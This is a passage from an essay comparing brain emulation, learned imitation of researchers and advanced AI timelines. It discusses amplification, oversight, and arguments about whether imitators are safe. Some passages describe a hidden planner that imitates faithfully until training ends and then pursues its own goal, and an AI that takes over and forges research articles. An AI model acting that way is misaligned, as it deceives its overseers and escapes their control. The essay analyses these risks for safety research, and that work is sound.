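For a suitable test, a scientist could record everything they read, wrote and ran for several months. A model trained on the earlier months would start from the scientist's notes on some later Monday, work on the same problem until Friday, and produce its own notes and results. Colleagues would then try to tell the model's week from the scientist's. The scientist would also have to do something like a second week from the same starting point, to show how much two attempts by the same person differ. That is the difficult part, because people can't forget what they learned the first time, so a close colleague's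 attempt might have to serve as a rough comparison.

### Speed

Learned imitations already run much faster than people. A version of the Chessformer network with 191 million parameters needs 7.6 billion arithmetic operations to choose a chess move, and Maia-3 is less than half that size. Even at a tenth of its full speed, an H100 chip can choose almost 900 moves a second. A person with three minutes for a 40-move game has an average of 4.5 seconds per move, so one chip could play as about 4,000 such people at once.

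Large language models write much faster than people speak or type. They commonly produce around 100 tokens a second, and a token is about three quarters of an English word, so they write about 4,500 words a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute and type at about 40. If a model writes nine tokens of hidden reasoning for every token it shows, its visible output is still about 450 words a minute, or three times the speed of speech.

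The cost is also low. An hour of continuous speech is about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens. At a fairly high price of $50 per million tokens, that costs 60 cents, or $6 with hidden reasoning included. Processing the instructions and the earlier conversation costs extra, but the total is still tiny compared with the $8,000 that an hour of thinking would cost for Binder's emulated brain. A more faithful imitation might require a larger model, or one that keeps updating its weights as it learns, but it could run 100 times slower than today's language models and still keep up with a person typing.

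## When each is expected, and how soon emulation could follow advanced AI

Nearly all published predictions of when human emulation will arrive are for brain emulation. Forecasters don't seem to have tried to predict when a learned imitation could stand in for a particular person for months, perhaps because there is no agreed test for this.

### Sandberg's simulation

The best-known date for brain emulation, 2064, comes from a computer simulation in Anders Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), though some papers wrongly credit it to the roadmap he and Bostrom wrote in 2008. Sandberg set four conditions for emulation: computers powerful enough to run a brain in the necessary detail, a project that can afford them, a way to scan a whole human brain in that detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. He then generated 100,000 random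 futures and recorded when each first met all four conditions.

He drew the necessary level of detail from a bell curve centred on roughly level 5 of the roadmap's table, where models track ion channels and currents, with a standard deviation of one level. The level determines how much computing power the emulation needs. The budget for computing could be anything from $1 million to $1 billion, with $1 million to $10 million as likely as $100 million to $1 billion. For the price of computing, he fitted S-shaped curves to random samples of the historical data, so progress levels off eventually, but at a different point in each future. Serious research on scanning began at a random date in the following 30 years and took about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. The neuroscience began on the same date, but Sandberg considered it the hardest part to estimate and gave it a standard deviation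 of 30 years. Emulation arrives when the last piece is ready:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\; T_{\text{scanning}},\; T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

Among the simulation runs in which emulation arrives, a quarter have it before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Only 2.4 percent have it before 2040. In 20 percent of all runs, computing never becomes good enough. Sandberg didn't try to estimate the chance that emulation is impossible for some other reason, such as a scan being unable to capture something that matters.

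Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Which one comes last affects how much warning people would get. If computing comes last, emulated animals will probably appear years before emulated people. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come after decades of little apparent progress. Sandberg advised being very skeptical of the predictions, because they mostly combine his own guesses.

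The economist Robin Hanson welcomed an earlier version of the model, which had a median of 2059, but found one assumption wildly implausible. In that version, the price of computing approached a permanent minimum by about 2040, while the money available to a project never grew, so in many runs nobody could ever afford an emulation. Sandberg later put the share of such runs at 51 percent. When he replaced the S-shaped curves with steady exponential growth, which removes the minimum price, the median moved later, to 2115, because the long-run trend is slower than the progress after 2000. Hanson's criticism is a good reason to raise the chance that emulation ever becomes affordable, but it doesn't clearly make the expected date earlier.

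Computing has become much less of an obstacle since 2014. Renting the 20,000 H100 chips in Binder's middle estimate would cost about $350 million a year. That is within Sandberg's range, but it assumes that a model at around level 5 is detailed enough. Sandberg's upper limit of $1 billion also looks low now that AI companies spend hundreds of billions. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a lack of experimental data as the main barrier, rather than hardware or algorithms.

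Scanning looks harder than Sandberg assumed. He allowed about ten years from the start of serious work to a finished scan of a human brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a project that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a *mouse* brain by 2028, and MIT's McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect a full mouse map to take another 10 to 15 years. If Sandberg ran the model again today, computing would probably be the last technology to arrive much less often, and scanning more often. It isn't obvious whether the median would be earlier or later.

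### Newer dates for brain emulation

In his Asimov Press essay, Max Schons suggests the late 2040s for the first human brain emulation, and calls this timeline optimistic. He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years and a mouse in the 2030s. The later dates depend on success with the smaller brains. The human date could also slip by 20 to 50 years, to between the late 2060s and the end of the century.

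Schons's date is for a generic emulation, which Binder thinks would also be frozen. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar but vaguer estimate of a few decades.

Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), a question still open on a public forecasting website, had a median forecast of November 2073 from 173 forecasters in October 2025. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from 2042 to 2207, so they were very uncertain about the date but thought emulation probably wouldn't happen soon.

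### Forecasts of advanced AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

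AI could be transformative without meeting that definition, since it might change the world before it masters every office job. On average, experts on the panel gave a 24 percent chance that AI's importance by 2040 will be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11 percent chance that it will be comparable to that of the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35 percent chance of a change at least as large as the agricultural revolution, compared with roughly 20 percent for AGI by 2039.

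Other methods give earlier dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that prediction markets and models based on computing power give central estimates in the 2030s. In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030. Sarma and colleagues also show how much the wording of the question matters. One large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the estimate from a year before.

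Paul Christiano, who once hoped to build safe AI out of imitations of people, now expects very powerful AI soon. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began a lecture in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody could stop them. In an interview a few days later, described in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Most of the panel would presumably disagree with him, but few people have thought about the subject for longer.

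Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own published projections of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 were also too slow.

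We can't judge how wrong a forecast for 2050 is from eighteen months of errors. But the institute's panel consists of the same kinds of forecasters, and AI progress nearly overtook one of its predictions before the survey closed. When the survey opened, the best AI could complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Eighteen days after the survey opened, Anthropic's Mythos model was at 3.1 hours.

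Forecasters sometimes move their dates later as well as earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

### What AI can already do

By late 2026, AI had solved important open problems in mathematics. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. It often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions.

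AI has progressed quickly enough to change some sceptics' minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls doubting a year earlier that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but says their solutions to important open mathematical problems have since shown that they can.

This isn't yet a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, but AI has reached the frontier of at least one science. Brain emulation has yet to produce a simulated worm that learns, and nobody has shown that a learned imitation can match one mathematician's work for a week. In mathematics, then, outperforming people came before imitating them accurately, as Yudkowsky predicted for Go. The comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation, because developers have spent far more on making AI capable than on making it resemble anyone.

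### The chance that brain emulation comes first

Schons's late 2040s is an optimistic date for emulation, while the panel's 2050 is a middling date for AI, so the two aren't directly comparable. Sandberg's quartiles are a better match for the panel's, since both describe a full range of outcomes, assuming the technology arrives.

Counting from 2026, Sandberg's quartiles are 27, 38 and 54 years away, and the panel's are 13, 24 and 39. Suppose that the logarithm of each waiting time follows a bell curve, so that a wait twice as long as the median is as likely as one half as long. This fits Sandberg's quartiles almost perfectly, and it gives 2.6 percent for emulation before 2040, close to his 2.4. The panel's quartiles fit less well. The chance that emulation comes first is then

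$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln m_A - \ln m_E}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_E}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $m_A$ and $m_E$ are the median waits for AI and emulation, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_E$ are the spreads of their logarithms, about 0.81 and 0.51. The correlation $\rho$ measures how far the two dates move together. If they are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and emulation comes first 32 percent of the time.

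The two arrival dates probably aren't independent. A war or a long recession would slow both technologies, while cheaper chips or better AI tools for scientists would speed up both. Emulation would come first mainly if it came early and AI came late, and shared causes make that combination less likely. The table shows how much difference this makes, and what happens if AI comes sooner than the panel expects but with the same proportional uncertainty.

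| Median date for AI | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 (the panel's experts) | 32% | 26% | 18% |
| 2036 (the middle of the 2030s) | 8% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 2030 (Metaculus) | 1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The chance that brain emulation comes first depends more on the date for AI than on the correlation. Todd's findings and the state of AI in late 2026 both support the lower rows, so that chance is probably a few percent at most if AI development continues without a long interruption.

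These figures assume that both technologies arrive. The panel gave a 20 percent chance that AGI won't exist by 2100, and in 20 percent of Sandberg's runs emulation never becomes affordable. Including both possibilities raises the 32 percent figure only to about 35 percent, because their effects nearly cancel.

A pause that affected only AI would change the result much more. If it added 20 years to each of the panel's dates, emulation would come first about 60 percent of the time.

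The chance that emulation comes before AI also has an upper limit, however the two arrival dates are correlated. Emulation can come first only if it arrives by 2040 or AI arrives after 2040. On Sandberg's figures, emulation has a 2.4 percent chance of arriving by 2040, so anyone who is 90 percent confident of AI by then can't consistently give emulation more than a 12.4 percent chance of coming first.

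In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 forecasters gave emulation a 1 percent chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. The site's dates for emulation are much more spread out than Sandberg's. If they were independent of the site's dates for AI, and the AI dates had the panel's spread, the chance would be about 11 percent. Either the forecasters believe the two dates are closely linked, or the people who answered each question hold different views.

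One reason to link the two timelines is that advanced AI could help build emulations. This can greatly shorten the gap between AI and emulation, but it can't put emulation first, because the AI has to exist before it can help.

### How long emulation would take with AI's help

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, Binder asks how quickly superintelligent AI could complete whole brain emulation if the AI arrived tomorrow. He assumes that it could do the thinking, programming and neuron tracing almost immediately. That leaves the physical work, most of which has to be done in sequence.

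| Step | What takes the time | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the update rules | Growing human neurons for one to three months per batch, with two to four batches | 3–12 |
| Testing on mice | Scanning a brain, running the emulation and comparing it with the animal's behaviour, at least once or twice | 2–4 |
| Scanning a person | Preparing and imaging the tissue, then reconstructing the brain | 2–4 |

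The steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. Binder estimates about six months at best, if simulations replace most of the experiments and everything works the first time, but says it could easily take more than a year. A cautious team might also want to test the method on monkeys before scanning a person.

Binder's own summary is less optimistic, with emulation arriving several years after AGI. This may be because the step-by-step estimate starts from superintelligence, which the first AI to match good professionals might need years to reach.

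The last step also needs a huge number of microscopes. If a human scan takes 16,000 microscope-years, finishing it in two to four months takes 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes. Binder estimates that the world makes a few hundred comparable instruments a year. He expects factories to produce the rest during the experiments on neurons and mice, so AI would have to expand the industry more than a hundredfold within about a year. Superintelligence with plenty of money and robots may be able to do that, but this is a much stronger assumption than fast software progress.

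A better scanning method could avoid this, but Binder doubts that even superintelligence would find one. The scan has to capture details about 15 nanometres across throughout 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, which amounts to petabytes of information. Methods that work on living brains are far too coarse. X-rays can image preserved tissue without slicing it, but so far only in blocks tens of micrometres across, and so slowly that a human brain would take millions of years. Another method labels each neuron with a DNA barcode, which would require a virus to infect all 86 billion neurons in a living person. Binder admits that he hasn't tried very hard to imagine what superintelligence might invent, so his minimum applies to known methods.

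Starting early wouldn't save much time either, by his estimate. All the work done on brain emulation before AGI would shorten the wait afterwards by half a month if AGI comes in three years, and by three months if it comes in twenty. A mouse connectome, for example, is useful only if its makers recorded the right molecules, and they can't know which ones are right until someone works out the update rules.

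Schons gives several reasons to doubt that AI will dramatically speed up brain emulation. The work has dozens of steps that depend on earlier ones, and each can fail. Chemistry limits the speed of much of the laboratory work, and the people who do it need years of hands-on practice. Equipment is expensive, and research on human brain tissue raises ethical questions. Scientists may also discover that a model needs hundreds of molecular markers for each neuron instead of a few.

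A simple formula shows how far apart Binder and Schons could be. Let $T$ be the time the project would take without advanced AI, $s$ the share of that time that AI can't shorten, and $k$ the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. The project then takes

$$T\left(s + \frac{1-s}{k}\right)$$

Schons's date, the late 2040s, is about 22 years after 2026. If AI can't shorten a tenth of that time, the project takes at least 2.2 years, however fast the rest becomes. If it can't shorten three tenths, the minimum is 6.6 years. Binder's 7 to 20 months would require the share to be between about 3 and 8 percent. The share could be that small, because some of the 22 years is spent waiting for money, training people and repeating badly chosen experiments, and a project with enough money can run many experiments at once. But it would leave little time for unexpected problems in the biology.

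Few other people have estimated the delay. Clark (2025), in *Brain uploading by October 2028?*, reports a forecast in which uploading goes from an emerging technology to an existing one in six months. By contrast, at the end of 2024, 49 forecasters gave a 1.5 percent chance on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* That seems too low if superintelligence follows soon after AGI and people want emulations. But AI that makes emulation possible may also make it a low priority, because there will be cheaper ways to do most kinds of thinking.

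Learned imitation avoids the tissue work but has its own minimum delay. If the records have to show how someone learns over a year, the recording takes a year, and no AI can shorten that. Recording requires no new invention, though, so it can begin before advanced AI exists. A scientist who started in December 2026 would have almost four years of records by the Metaculus date for general AI, but only one year if the fastest outcome Christiano describes comes true.

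## How accurate an imitation must be to be trusted with research

An imitation built from a few years of records would be rough, and its builders would have to decide how far to rely on it. That decision is harder in research than in most work because the people who want the results often can't check them. Christiano's amplification plan is a good first example because the imitations it is built from must meet a high standard.

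### Splitting a question among copies

Suppose the builders have an exact imitation of a chemist called Maria, which works for one day at a time. They want to know whether a 1,000-page safety file on a new drug contains a mistake that would change its conclusion. Maria can't read the file carefully in a day. So one copy of her divides it into ten parts and writes a question about each, such as whether the liver data support the proposed dose. Ten more copies each take one question and divide that part in the same way, and a hundred others read ten pages each. Each of the ten copies then combines ten reports into one, and the first copy combines their ten reports into a final answer. In all, 111 copies have worked for a day each.

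A contradiction between page 40 and page 900 is harder to catch, because no copy reads both pages. Some copies would have to list the claims in each part, and others compare the lists.

The builders then train a new model to give the group's answer directly. If this training works perfectly, a copy of Maria assisted by ten of these models does the work of 1,111 copies, and another round brings that to 11,111.

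The case for trusting exact copies is short, since a copy would falsify a report only if Maria would have done so in its place. Christiano points out in *Against mimicry* that imitation is an exceptionally simple way to rule out such failures. Yudkowsky agreed that this was the attraction, and said he would be more or less content for someone like Christiano to hold "the keys to the universe", expecting to get them back later.

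But a group of good people can produce something that none of them understands. Yudkowsky imagined workers who know only arithmetic in the morning and can learn algebra by the evening. He couldn't see how any number of them would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus, unless they blindly followed the steps of a larger program. In that case, their good intentions would have no effect on what the program did. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers letters in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese.

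Christiano replied that harmful aims come from particular kinds of optimisation, meaning a search for whatever achieves some result. He wanted to start with agents that don't search in harmful ways, and to combine them without adding a harmful search. He accepted that amplification can do no better than letting the person think for as long as they like. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided into small pieces, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

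### How fast the assurance fades

Exact copying also avoids what Yudkowsky calls the "X-and-only-X" problem, which is that no simple test shows that a program does what its users wanted *and nothing else*. For example, it is easy to train an AI to write a program that solves Rubik's cubes, because anyone can test whether the program solves them. But the program might also use the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer would write what the programmer would have written, with no hidden transmitter, so nobody would need to test for unwanted behavior. Yudkowsky thought that difficulties like this could easily add two years to a careful team's work.

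He didn't know how quickly this protection weakens as a copy gets worse, but he thought it depended on what was wrong with the copy. If a copy behaved exactly like Christiano with 5 fewer IQ points, and its builders *knew* this was the only difference, he would consider it fairly safe from hidden extras. If people merely couldn't tell a copy from a human, he would have no assurance, because the copy could still do anything harmful that people can't detect, and he thought many such actions could be lethal.

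The usual measure of fidelity doesn't capture this difference. Let $D$ be the divergence between a person and a copy over some stretch of work, and consider any act that the person would never commit. The chance $q$ that the copy commits it is limited by

$$q \le 1 - e^{-D}$$

In the 40-move game described earlier, an imitator that had studied five recorded games had a divergence of about 0.2 nats, and a judge who watched it play could hardly tell it from the person. But if a copy of a researcher had the same divergence over a day, then by the formula there could be up to an 18 percent chance per day that it would do something the researcher would never do. With a divergence of a millionth of a nat per day, that chance is at most one in a million for one copy. If 11,111 copies work a day each, the chance that at least one of them does such a thing is at most about 1.1 percent. These limits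 assume the copies are as accurate inside the bureaucracy as they were in the builders' tests.

These worst cases assume that all of a copy's error goes into one kind of bad act. The copy with 5 fewer IQ points would score very badly on this measure, because it would constantly choose different words and miss different ideas, but it would be much safer. The kind of errors a copy makes therefore matters more than the number.

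How accurate an imitation must be also depends on how well its results can be checked. If a computer can verify a mathematical proof, it hardly matters whether the author is trustworthy. A laboratory test can show whether a new catalyst works, though it could miss side effects that nobody looked for. But nobody can run a comparable test on advice that a powerful new AI is safe to release, at least not before releasing it. A lot of AI safety research can't be tested in advance either, so people would have to rely on the imitation's judgment and honesty.

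### Oversight in place of exactness

Christiano, who didn't expect to have perfect imitations, planned to deal with hidden extras in two other ways.

In informed oversight, a smarter system examines a weaker system's thinking as well as its output. For example, a network that writes a Rubik's cube program might share its internal numbers with a second network that explains why each line is there. Amplification produces the smarter system by having a hundred copies of a model work together, and these copies supervise the single model that will replace them.

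The other problem is reliability. The builders search for situations where the model is especially likely to do something terrible, try to prove that it won't, or study its internals closely enough to see why it wouldn't. Christiano called both problems hard, and said that if somebody convinced him either was impossible, he would largely accept that his plan was doomed.

This considerably lowers the standard for the copies. They can be slow, forgetful and often wrong, as long as they don't pursue harmful ends and the group is clever enough to catch a model that does. But the group has to succeed in every round. If it had a 5 percent chance of missing a serious fault in each round, then over ten rounds it would have about a 40 percent chance of missing at least one.

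Supervisors who are copies of one person also share that person's blind spots. If three independent reviewers each overlook a certain flaw 10 percent of the time, all three will overlook it about 0.1 percent of the time, while three copies of one reviewer may all overlook it nearly 10 percent of the time. Amplification would probably be safer with imitations of many different people, but the builders would need good records of all of them.

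Competition also limits the amount of checking. Christiano thought that a method that made AI even ten times slower would almost certainly lose to less careful projects. That leaves at most nine hours of supervision for each hour of work.

### Whether good imitators are safe by nature

Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitations would probably not cause human extinction even without such supervision. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then let everyone die. An imitation that did both would be an extremely poor one and easy to tell from a person. Training pushes a system towards being indistinguishable from people, so anyone who predicts such a disaster has to explain why training would fail so badly.

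One explanation, suggested by David Krueger in 2019, is that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would". Suppose an imitator has watched people book cheap flights. It might conclude that they always find the best method, and then search for the best method on its own. That search could lead it to take control of the airline, if doing so made a cheap flight more certain.

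Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to explain all of its records, which include many choices that were clearly not the best. The theory that people always act like humans is simpler than the theory that they act like humans in most situations and like perfect planners in a few. Nobody could collect records of only perfect choices, because people can't reliably recognise them. And no human has ever taken over the world to guarantee an ordinary goal, such as booking a flight.

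Another argument adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A network in training might come to contain a planner with its own goal. If the planner infers that training will change it when it predicts badly, it can imitate people faithfully until training ends and then pursue its goal. Until then, its behaviour would look the same to the builders as an honest imitator's.

Cohen and Hutter think such a planner would have almost nothing to do in an imitator. The network must already have a part that works out how a person would act, and during training the planner only has to approve that part's answer every time, which requires no planning. Training would therefore tend to repurpose the planner's share of the network. They also doubt that the planner would come to believe in a world that continues after its current calculation, since it exists only because it helps with the current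 prediction. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, partly because some networks use the same numbers for several jobs.

Their answer to Krueger is more convincing than their answer about hidden planners, because every record of an ordinary human choice is evidence against the perfect planner. The answer about hidden planners depends on what training does inside networks far more advanced than the ones they could examine.

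The best response to their basic argument is that nobody in the records ever had the opportunity to take over the world, which may be why nobody did. An imitation that runs as a million fast copies might have that opportunity. Records of ordinary life are weak evidence of what a person would do with that much power, and some people would surely keep it. An imitation that made itself dictator could therefore be an accurate imitation of somebody. This response is weaker against the claim about extinction, since hardly anyone would want to be left without other people. Defenders can also answer that many imitations would exist at once, each with some ability to stop the others.

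Avoiding extinction is a low standard for a researcher. An imitation could meet it and still give bad advice about which AI systems are safe.

The argument also covers only pure imitators, and today's language models aren't pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading ones as reinforcement learners held close to a model that only predicts. It shows that this restraint becomes unreliable when the predictor has to learn how a trusted person behaves. Even if the person would never take some harmful action, a predictor that is uncertain in an unfamiliar situation might give that action a probability of one in 1,000. The penalty for taking it is then $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats, and a large enough reward outweighs it. If the predictor knew the person's behavior perfectly, it would give the action zero probability, and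 the penalty would be infinite. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which resembles Cohen's idea of keeping a household on call.

### Asking for papers from the future

Someone with a good predictive model of text might try to skip the bureaucracy and ask directly for the research they want. They could give the model the heading of an article by a leading safety researcher, dated 2050, and let it write the rest. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth examined this idea in 2022, using himself as the safety researcher.

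His main objection is that the useful answers lie outside the data, since the model has learned from existing writing and the request is for something nobody has written yet. If the model stays close to its data, it will produce an article that Wentworth could have written already.

A worse problem arises if the model predicts well far beyond its data. It may predict that AI will probably have taken over the world by 2050, and that an article published then under Wentworth's name would likely come from an AI impersonating him. An accurate prediction of the article would contain whatever that AI wanted people to read.

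Some invented numbers show how quickly this can get worse. Suppose the model gives humanity a 1 in 32 chance of avoiding a takeover by 2050. Suppose also that Wentworth is certain to publish if humanity avoids it, and that an AI in control would forge such an article only once in a hundred futures. The probability that the AI wrote the article is then

$$\frac{\tfrac{31}{32} \times 0.01}{\tfrac{31}{32} \times 0.01 + \tfrac{1}{32}} \approx 0.24$$

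or 24 percent. If humanity's chance is one in a million, it is 99.99 percent. For an article dated next year, with a 3 percent chance of a takeover by then, it is only about 0.03 percent. Wentworth accordingly thinks it much safer to ask for work from the very near future, but such work also contains less that is new.

The builders could instead alter the model's internals so that it makes predictions for a world without a takeover. Wentworth thinks this works poorly when the risk of a takeover is high. If humanity has only a one-in-a-million chance of escaping one, most of the futures in which it does may involve a nuclear war or an asteroid, and few research articles would be written in those futures. He would prefer a simulation of researchers in a calm place with plenty of time, which is closer to a brain emulation than to a prediction.

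One reader suggested having the model predict the same day repeatedly. The simulated researcher wakes each morning on the same date, with notes from all the previous days but no memory of them. The model never has to predict the distant future, and the builders can sometimes ask the real researcher what they would do. As in Christiano's plan, the simulated researcher has to be accurate for only a day at a time, but it also has to understand notes on ideas it has never had time to absorb.

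Steven Byrnes, who proposed the chess test, thinks this would fail for really new ideas. In the discussion of *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines a language model trained only on text that contains no linear algebra. The model is then given several linear algebra textbooks to read, but its weights can't change. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books, because every new concept depends on others it hasn't learned. A person would spend weeks with the books, and her brain would change as she went. One reader replied that a model could learn to write explanations suited to itself and build on them, and that much useful AI research needs few new concepts.

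Nobody has reported running that experiment. AI's recent successes with open mathematical problems don't show that predicting a mathematician's next paper would have worked, because developers trained those systems with reinforcement learning as well as on human text.

Wentworth still considers this the best of what he calls the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". He would try it if human-level AI were a month away and nobody could delay it. He would start with dates in the near future and check each result for warnings before asking for more.

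### Human-like reasoning without copying anyone

*Cognitive Emulation*, a 2023 proposal from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls for AI that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", but doesn't try to copy any particular person. The system could use neural networks or ordinary programs, as long as its reasoning followed steps that people could recognise and nothing else went on in the background. Conjecture called any computation that works without anybody knowing why "Magic", and aimed to use as little of it as possible.

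People would trust a brain emulation because they trust the copying process, even though the emulation is as hard to understand as a brain. Conjecture instead wanted a system that people could trust because they understood it and could keep its abilities within the human range. One test is whether an organisation would behave much the same if these systems replaced its people. Conjecture expected to leave out most emotions, values and desires, so people couldn't hope that the system would inherit a decent person's conscience, as a copy might.

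Readers complained that Conjecture's proposal was more like a wish list than a research plan. Conjecture had held back the technical details because other companies were racing to build powerful AI. One reader thought the company had started several years too late to compete. Conjecture expected its route to be slower, and compared it to Deep Blue, which took far more specialised human work than AlphaZero and played much worse. If the comparison is right, human-like reasoning is again harder to build than a system that gets better results.

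The company continued for three more years. In February 2024, Conjecture announced in *2 Years* that it was "all in" on the idea and was breaking thinking tasks into simple building blocks. Its *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* describes assembling AI from components and using language models sparingly, for narrow and predictable jobs. Leahy and Alfour (2024) set out the company's plans that December in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. By then it was calling the approach "cognitive software". In March 2026 Connor Leahy, who had led Conjecture from the start, announced that the project was ending. He moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent extinction from superintelligence. The closure of one small company is weak evidence about the idea, but it is consistent with the doubts about whether the approach could compete.

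Others doubt that a safe AI has to resemble people at all. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith concedes that alien motives would be dangerous in an AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can. But he thinks people can avoid building such systems, particularly at the middling levels of ability that would already be useful for safety research. If he is right, an AI that did limited research tasks and had no long-term plans might be trustworthy enough without imitating anyone.

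### A faithful copy in strange circumstances

For brain emulations, some of the most worrying errors are chemical. About a tenth of a milligram of LSD can change how a person perceives and reasons for eight hours or more. Alcohol impairs judgment at a blood concentration of only 0.05 percent. Some people with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively for the first time when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, and often stop when their doctors reduce the dose. They keep their memories and intelligence, and their families may not notice anything until the money is gone.

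A brain emulation has to represent such chemistry with numbers, and its builders could easily set one of them slightly wrong. An emulated Maria whose synapses respond too strongly to dopamine might remember her childhood and convince her friends that she is the same person, yet take risks in her research that the original would never have taken. Yudkowsky warned about copies like this, which people can't tell from the original but have faults nobody knows how to look for. If the builders don't yet understand the update rules, the fault might also grow as she learns.

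The builders could look for such faults by giving the emulation the same tests of judgment that Maria took before the scan. They would have to choose the tests well in advance, since she can't take any more after the scan.

Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy. In the comments under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Wei Dai shared another reader's concern that humans, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. An emulated researcher would be in very unusual circumstances. If she ran at a hundred times human speed, a colleague's week away would last nearly two years for her. She might know that a thousand copies of her exist, that a company can edit or delete any of them, and that her advice will affect who controls the most powerful AI. Conjecture doesn't expect human thinking to hold up especially well under such conditions. It thinks the advantage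 of human-like systems is that we have long experience of the conditions under which people behave tolerably.

Byrnes argues more hopefully in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that if people can bring about a good future, AI that is sufficiently like people probably can too, and if people can't, we are doomed in any case. But people have got this far in large groups whose members disagree, think at about the same speed and can remove bad leaders. A thousand fast copies of one chemist have none of these protections.

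The builders could keep a copy's life as ordinary as possible, with short working days, normal speed and frequent contact with people she knows. These precautions would make her less useful. A copy that starts over each morning can't accumulate the months of learning that hard research takes, and one that thinks at normal speed may cost far more than employing the original chemist.

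## What the order of arrival means for plans that use automated researchers

Some plans to automate AI safety research, such as Christiano's amplification plan and Cole Wyeth's proposal, would use emulated people. A more common proposal is to use ordinary AI systems. If accurate emulation arrives only after AI that can do great harm, emulated researchers won't be available during the most dangerous period. Ordinary AI systems will be available, but people will need some reason to trust them other than resemblance to an honest person.

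### Emulated researchers that arrive late

Yudkowsky pointed out that plans that need perfect imitations face a dangerous delay before the imitations arrive. During that time, a careful team has to stop every careless team or find another way to stay safe, in which case it doesn't need the imitations to get through that period. Binder's estimates of the delay for brain emulation range from about six months to several years.

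The other consequence, on Yudkowsky's account, is that people would have to rely on a superintelligence to make the imitations, even though they want imitations because they wouldn't trust a superintelligence. If that AI had aims of its own, it could produce a copy of Maria, the chemist from the earlier example, that passes every test her colleagues can think of and still gives advice that serves those aims.

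Yudkowsky was writing about learned imitation, but a brain emulation built quickly with AI's help has a similar problem. The AI would design the experiments, trace the neurons and work out the update rules. People could check some of this by comparing a sample of traced neurons with the images by hand, or by having rival companies' systems trace the same tissue. An error in the update rules is harder to catch, because it might show only after the emulation has been learning for months.

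Dependence is less of a problem where narrow tools are enough, since a program that traces neurons doesn't need other abilities. It is also less of a problem for rough imitations like the ones Christiano had in mind, because a weaker AI could learn them. But people would have less reason to trust those imitations.

### Automated research in 2026

AI companies give different accounts of how far AI has sped up their research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. In late November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement, here meaning AI helping people to build its successors,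 as a major factor in Google DeepMind's growing capabilities.

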